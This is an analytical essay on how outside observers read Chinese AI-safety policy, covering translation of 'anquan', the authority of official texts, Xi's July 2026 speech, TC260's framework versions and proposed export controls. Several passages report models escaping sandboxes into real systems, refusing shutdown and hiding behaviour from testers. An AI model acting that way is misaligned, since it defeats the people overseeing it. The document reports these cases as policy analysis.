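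*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes two different dangers that Framework 2.0 calls "loss of control". The first is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in which extremists get this knowledge from a model that may be working as designed. To prevent this, the framework proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data. The second is that humans lose control of an advanced AI system, for which the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. A system trained on filtered data could still ignore its operators, and an off switch would not remove weapons knowledge from a model that criminals have already downloaded. China Daily's article nevertheless discusses both dangers under the heading "Preventing loss of control".

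The proposed remedy is thus a good guide to what an ambiguous word means. Chinese leaders have called for "emergency response" systems for AI, for example. According to Sheehan, the first Chinese technical document on emergency response for generative AI mostly concerned harmful content, with some material on data, cybersecurity and tampering with models, although the term sounds like preparation for a rogue model. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, calls the events covered by TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies "AI security incidents" and notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

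### Two official translations that differ from the Chinese

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates word for word as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" before "development", omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Someone who reads only CnAISDA's English name could conclude that it puts safety ahead of development and is an organisation with its own members and structure. The Chinese name puts development first and describes a research network, which is closer to what CnAISDA is. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while development stays the main focus at home. They also think the word "association" may have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government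 bodies from other countries.

The Chinese name follows a standard official formula that calls for equal emphasis on development and *anquan* and routinely puts development first. The order is therefore not strong evidence of priorities either, and a Chinese official would probably not read it as downgrading safety.

CnAISDA's English name has also varied. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with the literal version, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA, called it a "Network" in an English-language article just after the launch. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, also called it a "Network". A search for only the official English name would miss all three.

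The launch document has a more important mismatch. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警) about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. In AI safety, a threshold implies that someone measures a model's abilities and acts when they pass a set level. A reader of the English version could report that leading Chinese experts had proposed such a system, but the Chinese text supports only the more general point that they wanted warnings about extreme risks. Both versions call for scientific consensus on "red lines".

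The second case comes from Framework 2.0, which TC260 published in Chinese and English in September 2025. Sheehan quotes its definition of AI risks and notes that the Chinese text includes "secondary risks", while the official English text does not. The English text names inherent technical risks and application-level risks, then says that misuse could lead to "real-world and cognitive" risks and even catastrophic ones.

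The framework has a third category of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls "derivative risks from AI applications", but a reader of that passage would conclude that there are only two main categories and that everything else results from misuse. Under this third category, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation. These can happen without anyone misusing AI. Jiang also places in this category the possibility that AI becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The English passage therefore obscures the label for the part of the framework that many foreign safety researchers would most want to read.

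The missing term also hides a connection between documents. Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" in July 2026, and Sheehan thinks this pairing first became prominent with Framework 2.0, a technical document from the previous year. Someone who knew only the English definition would have no reason to think Xi was echoing it.

"Secondary" and "derivative" appear to be two translations of the same term. "Derivative" is probably safer, because "secondary" can also mean "less important". The omission may be limited to the passage that Sheehan quotes, since SESEC and China Daily both describe the third category in English. Both present it as new in version 2.0, but Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having all three categories. Concordia AI was writing about version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, so observers now have another pair of texts to compare.

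### How a keyword count goes wrong

Counting how often *anquan* appears can give a wrong measure of concern, even if the search works perfectly. Word counts are attractive because a computer can search thousands of documents that nobody has time to read. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry publishes the same number of AI documents in each of two years, and that each document using *anquan* uses it in only one sense.

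| Sense of *anquan* (invented figures) | Documents in year 1 | Documents in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data security | 30 | 60 |
| Political content | 20 | 30 |
| Accidents, misuse or loss of human control | 10 | 10 |
| Total containing 安全 | 60 | 100 |

An analyst who searches for 安全 finds 60 documents in the first year and 100 in the second. Ten documents in each year are about accidents, misuse or loss of human control, so their share falls from one in six to one in ten. If the analyst translates the word as "safety", they will report a two-thirds rise in attention to AI safety.

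Real documents are harder to count because they mix senses, as the sentence from CAICT does. Names can also produce false hits. TC260's full Chinese name includes the words for "network security", so any document that prints the name counts as a hit, whatever its subject.

A narrower search term helps only a little. Searching for 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*", leaves out most mentions of cybersecurity, but the phrase is still ambiguous, which is why Concordia uses its double form. A search for *shikong* would include documents about faulty factory equipment and miss those that use only the longer phrase about human control. Counting "safety" in official English versions is worse, because the total can rise when a translator's word choice changes but the Chinese doesn't.

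A slower remedy is for people who read Chinese to label the sense of the keyword in a random sample of the search hits, with a category for uses that have more than one sense. Two readers should label the same sample separately, since frequent disagreement would show that the categories are too vague to support a trend. They should also read some documents without the keyword to find out what the search misses.

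### What machine translation changes

By 2026 an observer who doesn't read Chinese can use a general-purpose AI model to get a readable draft translation of most policy documents in minutes, though it still needs checking. The wait for a specialist translator is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2017, particularly for local rules and draft standards that nobody would have paid to translate.

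Observers can also compare official English translations with machine translations. Sheehan used Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce a more literal version of Xi's sentence on preventing loss of control. In the literal version, the faster AI develops, the more promptly the measures must improve. The official English expresses this link more loosely, but Sheehan judged that it was not fundamentally misleading. Both versions used the phrase "loss of control", which left the main ambiguity unresolved, so he had to add a warning that the phrase does not always refer to human control.

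A literal machine translation can also catch human mistakes. In the official English version of the same speech, China lays great emphasis on "safety and security in AI development". Sheehan points out that the Chinese is a standard formula, 发展与安全并重, but he translates it as "equal emphasis on safety and security". The first word, 发展, means "development", so the formula balances development against *anquan*. Both English versions lose that balance and overstate the emphasis on safety. Sheehan knows the formula well but was writing quickly, and a literal machine translation would probably have exposed the mistake.

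A new translation, by a person or a machine, can also make a document harder to find. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, a news item from a civil-society project on digital policy, calls Framework 2.0 a "Framework for Security Governance", although the official English title has "Safety". Either translation is defensible, but a reader who searches for the official title may miss the item or assume it describes another document.

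The ambiguity can also make security work look like safety work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners published a Chinese version of their *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The title of NCSC's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024) uses *anquan* for "secure". A model translating that title back into English without the original could reasonably produce "Guide to Developing Safe AI Systems", which would make a cybersecurity guide look like one about AI accidents.

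Sheehan's single example from Claude does not show how often AI models choose the wrong sense of *anquan*. Nor would general scores for translation quality, because "safe" and "secure" are both correct dictionary translations. A useful test would use passages where several specialists agreed on the sense, and count how often each model matched them. It would also need long documents, to check whether each model translates a recurring term consistently.

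Specialists still have to recognise set phrases, trace them to earlier documents and notice when two official versions differ. A model can help with some of this if given the right documents, but choosing them takes knowledge of the field. Sheehan could connect Xi's "secondary risks" to Framework 2.0 because he had already studied the framework. Observers without that background can at least ask a model to leave *anquan*, *kekong* and *shikong* untranslated. The draft will be less pleasant to read, but a specialist will be able to see which sentences to check.

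## Judging how much an official text means

Even a perfect translation does not show how much a text matters. China's leaders, ministries, technical committees and professors all publish views on AI risk, often in the same vocabulary. A foreign reader who cannot tell these sources apart may report a professor's proposal as government policy.

### A rough order of authority

Observers usually begin by asking who issued a text. The table runs from the most politically weighty kind of text to the least.

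| Kind of text | Example | Does it bind companies? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | No | Which subjects and words have the leader's backing |
| Politburo study session | The April 2025 session on AI | No | What the leadership chose to discuss |
| Party or State Council plan | The 2017 national AI plan | Not directly, but it sets tasks for agencies | Goals, and who is responsible for them |
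| Law or binding regulation | The 2026 regulation on AI companions | Yes | What the state is ready to require |
| Standard or framework | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | Only if it is a mandatory standard | What regulators may require later |
| State think-tank report | CAICT's reports on AI safety | No | How official advisers sort the problems |
| Scholars' draft law | "Model AI laws" by two groups of legal scholars | No | Which options experts are discussing |

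Unlike a CAC regulation, Xi's speech does not legally oblige companies to do anything, but it carries political weight. People throughout the system use a leader's words for their own purposes. According to Sheehan, a connection to something Xi said helps in "everything from regulatory fights to major grant applications".

A high-ranking text can also contain little of substance. AI Safety in China reported that the AI clause added to China's revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements. The regulation on AI companions ranks below a national law, but it sets requirements for companies. Concordia AI covered that regulation alongside a 90-page TC260 research report on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The research report identifies 11 security threats but does not require anyone to act on them.

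The purpose of a text also matters. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals. It appeared to be the first document directly from the central government to highlight this danger, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI, but this may not mean that Beijing worries mainly about chemical weapons. The newsletter suggests that China may have wanted to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had recently co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Other Chinese government bodies have discussed AI-related biological and nuclear risks.

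Politburo study sessions are hard to interpret despite their high rank, because outsiders see only summaries. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the April 2025 session, warned at the World AI Conference that July about losing control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but his public warning does not show that he did.

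Scholars' draft laws are the easiest texts to overrate. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the model laws, has argued that the State Council should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether a comprehensive AI law is needed. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but AI Safety in China judged that legislative plans in 2025 suggested no rush to pass it. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Such research is still a long way from a bill, let alone one that grants the power Zhou proposes.

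### Following one phrase from text to text

A set phrase is a fixed wording that party and government bodies repeat across documents. Because drafters normally reuse such phrases unchanged, a new or altered one can signal a change in policy. One example is 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

An observer first looks for the earliest text that contains the exact Chinese words, since English translations vary. The earliest that Sheehan knows of is the 2021 set of ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs the committee.

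The observer then records each later appearance, with its issuer and purpose.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | Ministry's expert committee | Ethical guidance |
| 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi | Diplomatic proposal |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference speech | Xi | Second of four proposals to other countries |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, under CAC guidance | Principle for preventing loss of control |
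| October 2026 | Statement on export controls | Ministry of Commerce | Justification for restricting technology transfers |

An expert committee used the phrase first, Xi adopted it within two years, and bodies below him then took it up. Xi's adoption is more informative than the later spread, because a committee cannot make him use its wording, while officials routinely repeat what he has said.

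An analyst can judge how much of a phrase's spread is copying by comparing the words around it. In the speech published as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, then for a firm safety bottom line, the prevention of abuse, and human control. Principle 1.5 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists the same items in the same order, and the Framework's preface copies a sentence from the speech about connected machines and human-machine collaboration. In October a Commerce Ministry spokesperson also mentioned the security baseline, misuse and human control in that order, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An analyst who counted the speech, the Framework and the ministry's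 statement as three expressions of concern would mostly be counting the same statement three times.

Even so, an agency's choice of which words to borrow can be informative. The Commerce Ministry used Xi's sentence on human control when it explained new export controls. Immediately after that sentence, Xi had urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

The last step is to look for wording that is new at its level of authority. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), identifies the July speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*) specific to AI. He had raised the idea at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general. TC260 had already made preventing loss of control a principle of its framework in September 2025, a change that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai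 AI Lab called a "major leap", according to China Daily. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that three government agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents in May 2026. Xi's speech therefore backed a concern that lower bodies had already put in writing.

### Two accounts of a CAICT report

Many foreign readers know Chinese think-tank reports only from summaries, so it can be hard to tell whether two observers have read the same report. *AI Safety in China* describes a 58-page report on AI safety that CAICT released on 24 November 2025. Ding, working from the first half of a slide version, describes CAICT's "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (2025)".

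Concordia's newsletter and Ding each describe a general CAICT report on AI safety from 2025. It is probably the same report, since CAICT published one long report on the subject in each of the two previous years, but Ding gives no release date or page count to confirm this. The newsletter lists "alignment resistance" among the frontier risks, while Ding translates a heading about "value alignment lapses", which may or may not be the same item. Both mention tests of 15 models, but the newsletter describes security tests of coding models and Ding describes hallucination rates (how often models make things up). Comparing the Chinese title pages would show whether the two reports are the same.

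Of the two, only the newsletter reports how CAICT ranks the risks, so Ding's account cannot confirm the ranking. CAICT ranks them by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "medium-low priority" because it considers this risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are less severe but get medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature.

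It would be unfair to quote only the priority as evidence that China is unconcerned, or only the severity as evidence that it is alarmed. The priority is mainly a judgement about timing, and by CAICT's own method it should rise as the danger becomes more likely. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

How much weight the report deserves also depends on who wrote it. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry, so its ranking does not commit the CAC. Ding says the report he read has four authors, with ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. If it is the same report, its views may have some support outside the think tank, although officials can contribute to a study without their ministry endorsing it.

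### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 is unusually good evidence, because it comes from China's top leader and the full text is public. Sheehan calls it Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far. Most of it is about openness, development and help for poorer countries, though safety is the second of Xi's four main points. Loss of control comes up near the end, in a sentence that the official English translation splits in two. Sheehan obtained the literal version below from Claude. On 15 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said something very similar, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

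| Official English, July | Literal version | Foreign Ministry, September |
|---|---|---|
| "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" | "The faster artificial intelligence technology develops" | "As AI develops at an incredible speed, it's all the more important" |
| "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" | "the more accurately the scale and measure of regulatory governance must be grasped" | "to calibrate regulation and governance on AI" |
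| "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | "the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must be improved" | "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" |

Like the literal version, the ministry's September wording links faster progress to more urgent safeguards and includes the word "promptly", so the stronger reading is unlikely to be a machine translation error.

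Guo also spoke of equal emphasis on development and security (发展与安全并重), a balance that the official English version of the speech lost.

Equal emphasis gives officials no rule for choosing between the two goals when they conflict. After stating the formula, TC260's Framework 3.0 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the "starting point and goal" of governance. An official could cite that passage to support either a fast launch or a delay.

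Specialists read Xi's speech in different ways. Sheehan thought the closing language was significantly stronger than usual. Just before it, Xi quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan took as a possible hint that China would change course if AI did. But he did not assume that Xi was referring to humans losing control of AI.

Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But she thought Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" might hint at such a concern. She also pointed to an essay published a day earlier in the party's main theoretical journal that suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement. She thought the test was whether the speech would lead to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the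 industry.

In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted tighter regulation, most likely more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter limits on what companies could release. She also thought Beijing was not yet ready to give up open-source AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argued that Chinese leaders had been able to treat the most advanced risks as distant while Chinese models lagged, but now had a reason to reassure foreign customers. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

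Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets the references to human control in Xi's speech as resistance to AGI that trains itself and becomes superintelligent. The speech mentions neither AGI nor AI that trains itself, so it cannot support this inference about Chinese policy on its own.

### What officials said in September

The first useful test came on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, described five security challenges from AI at a press conference. One was that advanced models could escape control. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she referred to recent cases in which models had broken out of isolated test environments (sandboxes) and entered real systems. Here loss of control clearly means AI acting outside the limits people set for it. This shows how Xi's cyber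 regulator uses the term, but it does not prove that Xi meant the same thing.

Wang's remarks on biology are easier to misread. AI Safety in China (2026) covered the CAC's warnings under a headline about "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Safety specialists would probably take "AIxBio" to include help with making biological weapons. But Global Times reported Wang saying only that AI made it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics and could lead to more violations of research ethics. This is close to a passage on scientific ethics in Framework 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment article by Sheehan and Singer describes. The framework treats weapons knowledge separately. Wang may have said more than Global Times reported, but its account shows her warning only about research ethics.

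Two weeks later, officials appeared to contradict each other. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. It centres on political security and warns of fake videos of officials, foreign espionage and American models that could attack Chinese networks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The next day Guo complained of "fearmongering" when reporters asked about American warnings, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The day after, he repeated Xi's line about preventing loss of control.

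Guo's statements are compatible with each other if he was rejecting American proposals to contain China while accepting that AI is dangerous. Chen's essay shows that the security ministry has its own priorities. An observer who quoted only Chen would conclude that Beijing mainly fears for the party's hold on power, whereas quoting only Wang would put far more weight on the risk of models escaping.

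### How the Framework changed

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the framework was written under CAC guidance, with contributions from research institutes and companies. It remains advisory, but comparing the three versions shows how official technical bodies have changed their description of the danger.

| Version | Treatment of loss of control | Other notable content |
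|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | A brief, vague passage on employment |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence first; adds the principle of preventing loss of control | More on jobs, emotional dependence and catastrophic risks |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Cites reports of models refusing shutdown, hiding their behaviour from testers and breaking into outside systems | Separate treatment of agents and robots, five risk levels, supervised trials |

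The wording for the first two versions comes from NDTV and the Carnegie article. OhmyNews, a Korean news site, describes the risk levels and supervised trials among the additions in 3.0.

The drafters first treated loss of control as a possibility they could not rule out. Version 3.0 describes reported incidents and places related risks in all three of its main categories. It classifies a model resisting its operators as an inherent risk, an agent launching a cyberattack on its own as an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary risk. Under CAICT's method, the reported incidents would deserve higher priority than a hypothetical AGI because current systems already show the problem.

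The preface to 3.0 also comes closer to Chatham House's reading than Xi's speech. In it, TC260 says AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance over whether humans can still foresee and control where it is heading. But a call for vigilance is much weaker than a call to resist AGI, and the same document encourages innovation.

Some of the risks in 3.0 have little to do with what most Western researchers call safety. It lists other countries' export controls as an inherent risk because these controls can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews also found that the criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A reader who read only the passages on rogue models would miss much of what the drafters consider safety.

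The speech can explain only part of the new version. Version 3.0 repeats Xi's wording, but TC260 had released earlier versions in each of the previous two Septembers and would probably have published another without the speech. Releasing an update also fit the CAC's usual practice. In 2025 Geopolitechs noted that the agency had not hurried to issue more binding AI rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates.

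### The export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that most of the announcement is a draft, with public comments due by 15 November. But one requirement took effect at once. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license.

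A Commerce Ministry spokesperson gave safety reasons for the proposed export controls, citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state actors and the need to keep AI under human control. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is routine management and not directed at a specific country. Foreign coverage emphasised competition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and its rivalry with Washington.

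The technical criteria are better evidence of purpose than any of these descriptions. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists some that fit the safety explanation well. The draft would ban exports of AI with powerful cyberattack abilities, measured partly by how well it escapes sandboxes and copies itself. Applying that ban would require testing for the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

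Other criteria fit the competition explanation better. According to Colville, an export would need a licence if the model had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. A safety regulator might also use size and training computation, since they roughly indicate capability, but a high usage ranking mainly indicates commercial success. The wider list also covers chip designs, solar technology and translation systems for languages spoken in China.

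Press accounts also differ on how the criteria combine. Colville treats training on "important data" as a separate reason for requiring a licence, while The Straits Times links it to the two-trillion-parameter threshold. The difference could determine whether a company needs a licence, so anyone advising a company should read the Chinese draft.

The draft does not restrict foreigners from using Chinese models over the internet while the models stay on the company's own computers. This fits both explanations, because the company can block dangerous requests and keep its technology secret. But an export ban does not stop a company from using a model inside China, even if the model escapes sandboxes. If the main aim were to keep AI under human control, the government would also need domestic rules for such models.

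In July, Arcesati asked whether the emerging discussion of export controls reflected worries about alignment or about losing technology and know-how. The draft suggests mostly worries about losing technology and know-how, though its rules on cyber abilities also reflect a real concern for safety. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since June, so Xi's speech is unlikely to have prompted the policy.

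So far, Schaefer's forecast of stricter limits on releases looks partly right, at least for releases abroad, and Sheehan's reading on open source has held up. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and would allow automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI. Colville asks whether those licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicted that Beijing would sort open-weight models into tiers, and the draft's mix of bans, licences and exemptions comes close to that. On 29 October, AI Safety in China summed up the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

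### Budgets, binding rules and enforcement

Speeches and frameworks are easy to issue, so observers learn more about the state's intent when it spends money, imposes duties companies would rather avoid, or punishes someone for breaking a rule.

Sheehan thought Xi's words could be "a big boost" to people working on loss of control, whose work he described as relatively early-stage. An observer could test this directly by looking for research grants on the subject after July 2026, comparing the amounts with earlier years, and checking whether the funding notices cite the speech. A new budget for CnAISDA, which ChinaTalk found had none of its own, would also mean more than another statement from its members.

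The binding rule most worth watching is a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which China has begun drafting. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard. The May 2026 policy on agents already calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. The standard will be strong evidence that the state takes loss of control seriously if it requires companies to show, before release, that an agent obeys a shutdown command. If it mostly covers passwords, data protection and record-keeping, it could still be useful for security but would be little evidence of concern about loss of control.

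A costly rule shows that the government is serious, but not necessarily what it is trying to achieve. The export controls could cost Chinese AI companies foreign business, so they are unlikely to be just for show. The first licence decisions should reveal more about their purpose. Refusing licences for models that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks would support the ministry's safety explanation, while refusing them for popular models with no unusual dangers would point to commercial or strategic motives.

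The state already enforces its rules on political content before companies launch AI services, so it can hold back a model. A comparable case for loss of control would be a regulator delaying a launch because an agent had escaped its test environment. Foreign observers might never hear of such a delay, because Chinese companies do not have to disclose incidents publicly. The lack of a known case by the end of October 2026 is therefore weak evidence of indifference, especially since the mandatory standard was still being drafted and the export list was open for comment.

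## What Chinese researchers' statements can show

Observers also listen to scientists to anticipate where Chinese AI policy may go, because ideas often circulate among advisers before officials adopt them. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. For example, the phrase about keeping AI under human control went from a committee chaired by Xue Lan to Xi's speeches.

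The success of one phrase does not show how often leaders take scientists' advice. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but China did not pause. An adviser may also propose something because leaders already favour it. Scientists' statements are therefore better evidence of which options people are discussing than of which ones leaders will choose.

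Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, argues in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that experts have the most freedom to speak before the leadership has settled on a view, so what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think. By this reasoning, a scientist who warned about loss of control in 2021 was probably giving a personal opinion, while one who did so after Xi's July 2026 speech may have been repeating Xi.

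### Collecting quotations and reading a few people closely

The quickest way to use such statements is to collect them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page memo of quotations from Chinese leaders, diplomats and scholars, meant to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. The memo comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A legislator can read it in five minutes and follow its footnotes to the sources.

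The July 2026 edition has 12 entries but names only four scholars: Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Xiao Qian. The first three are leading figures in CnAISDA, and Xiao works at the Tsinghua centre led by Fu Ying, who announced CnAISDA. Zeng appears in four of the 12 entries. The memo is therefore weak evidence of how many other scientists share these views.

Most of the statements were also made to foreign or international audiences, including at the World Economic Forum, at the UN Security Council and on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Using them is reasonable for MIRI's purpose, since a government that wants to negotiate has to tell other governments so. But they are weaker evidence of what worries Chinese officials in private.

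Short quotations also lose their context. MIRI introduces Xi's sentence on loss of control as a warning that AI could escape human control, although Sheehan did not assume that Xi meant this. In both editions of the memo, MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after its launch. It cites the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA, which came out that June, so someone may have confused the two dates. In the April edition, MIRI quoted The Economist's claim that Xi took the "doomers" seriously. It improved the July edition by dropping that quotation and adding Xi's own speech.

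*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) is a broader collection, with quotations from both countries. It presents scholars' warnings about advanced AI alongside Chinese requirements to monitor what users type, and attributes concern about existential risk to an influential minority of Chinese scholars. Readers get a better sense of proportion when a collection includes material that doesn't support one side.

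Elmgren instead reads three scientists at length: Huang, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of China's AI field. He chose them because they are among the most vocal on safety but have had less Western coverage than some others.

Following a researcher's statements over several years helps show what a striking remark meant. In 2022 Zhang said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and the danger he considered already significant was fraud using deepfakes, but in a list of quotations the remark would look like a warning about rogue AI. In the same period he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He has separately warned that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and those remarks are better evidence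 of that concern.

Close reading can also show that a document is weaker than its title suggests. In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures for the risks of AGI, one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. The paper recommends basing AGI on meta-learning, or learning how to learn. It lists easier interpretation of models and the development of human-like consciousness as separate benefits of this approach, but elsewhere it treats consciousness as something that could help AI evade human control. Elmgren thinks the authors may be using the word in two senses, and he finds much of the paper unclear. The paper shows that they were thinking about AGI risk in 2021, but not that they had a workable plan.

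This approach takes much longer than collecting quotations, and its results are no more representative. Elmgren picked people who talk about safety, so his essay cannot show how many senior scientists never mention it.

### Testing whether a scientist means it

Some foreigners doubt that these warnings reflect any real debate in China. At a congressional hearing in 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about AI risks. A more cynical view is that Chinese scientists express concern to reassure foreigners while nobody in China intends to be careful.

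Elmgren replies that his sources are mostly in Chinese and were not promoted abroad. He argues that if the statements were a campaign to fool foreigners, its organisers were incompetent, and its main effect was on Chinese public opinion. This argument is strong for the statements he collected but much weaker for the speeches to international bodies in MIRI's memo.

It also does not rule out that the speaker is performing for Chinese listeners. Elmgren acknowledges that a prominent person may repeat a message because they were told to. He also points out that Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI safeguards, which gives him a reason to emphasise the dangers.

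Elmgren does not set out a formal test of sincerity, but his essay suggests five things to check. The table applies them to Huang.

| What to check | Why it helps | Huang's record |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A text in Chinese is a poor way to impress foreigners | His 2015 article on machine intelligence ends with a line from Alan Turing in Classical Chinese |
| Audience | Speakers adjust their message to their listeners | He has often commented on AI risks in China, but the pause letter was international |
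| Date | Early statements are less likely to follow a fashion or an official line | He discussed superhuman AI in 2015 and its risks at length in 2021 |
| Cost to the speaker | People have less reason to fake a view that hurts them | He backed a pause while leading figures at BAAI were promoting AI development |
| Follow-up in research | Work takes money and staff | BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research |

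The language and dates count in Huang's favour, though the 2015 article is better evidence of interest than of worry. In it he hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted he might be too optimistic. It is safer to date his concern from the 2021 paper.

Huang's signature on the pause letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because he gave up little by signing. A pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have restrained OpenAI first and might have helped Chinese developers catch up. In mid-2025 he argued for building better defences rather than slowing AI down, which he compared to making stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the pause.

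The main problem is that BAAI's research does not reflect Huang's call to invest as much in responding to risks as in development. This does not prove that he is insincere, since he may lack the money or authority to change BAAI's priorities. Most likely, Huang really thinks advanced AI could be dangerous, but his speeches are a poor guide to what BAAI will do.

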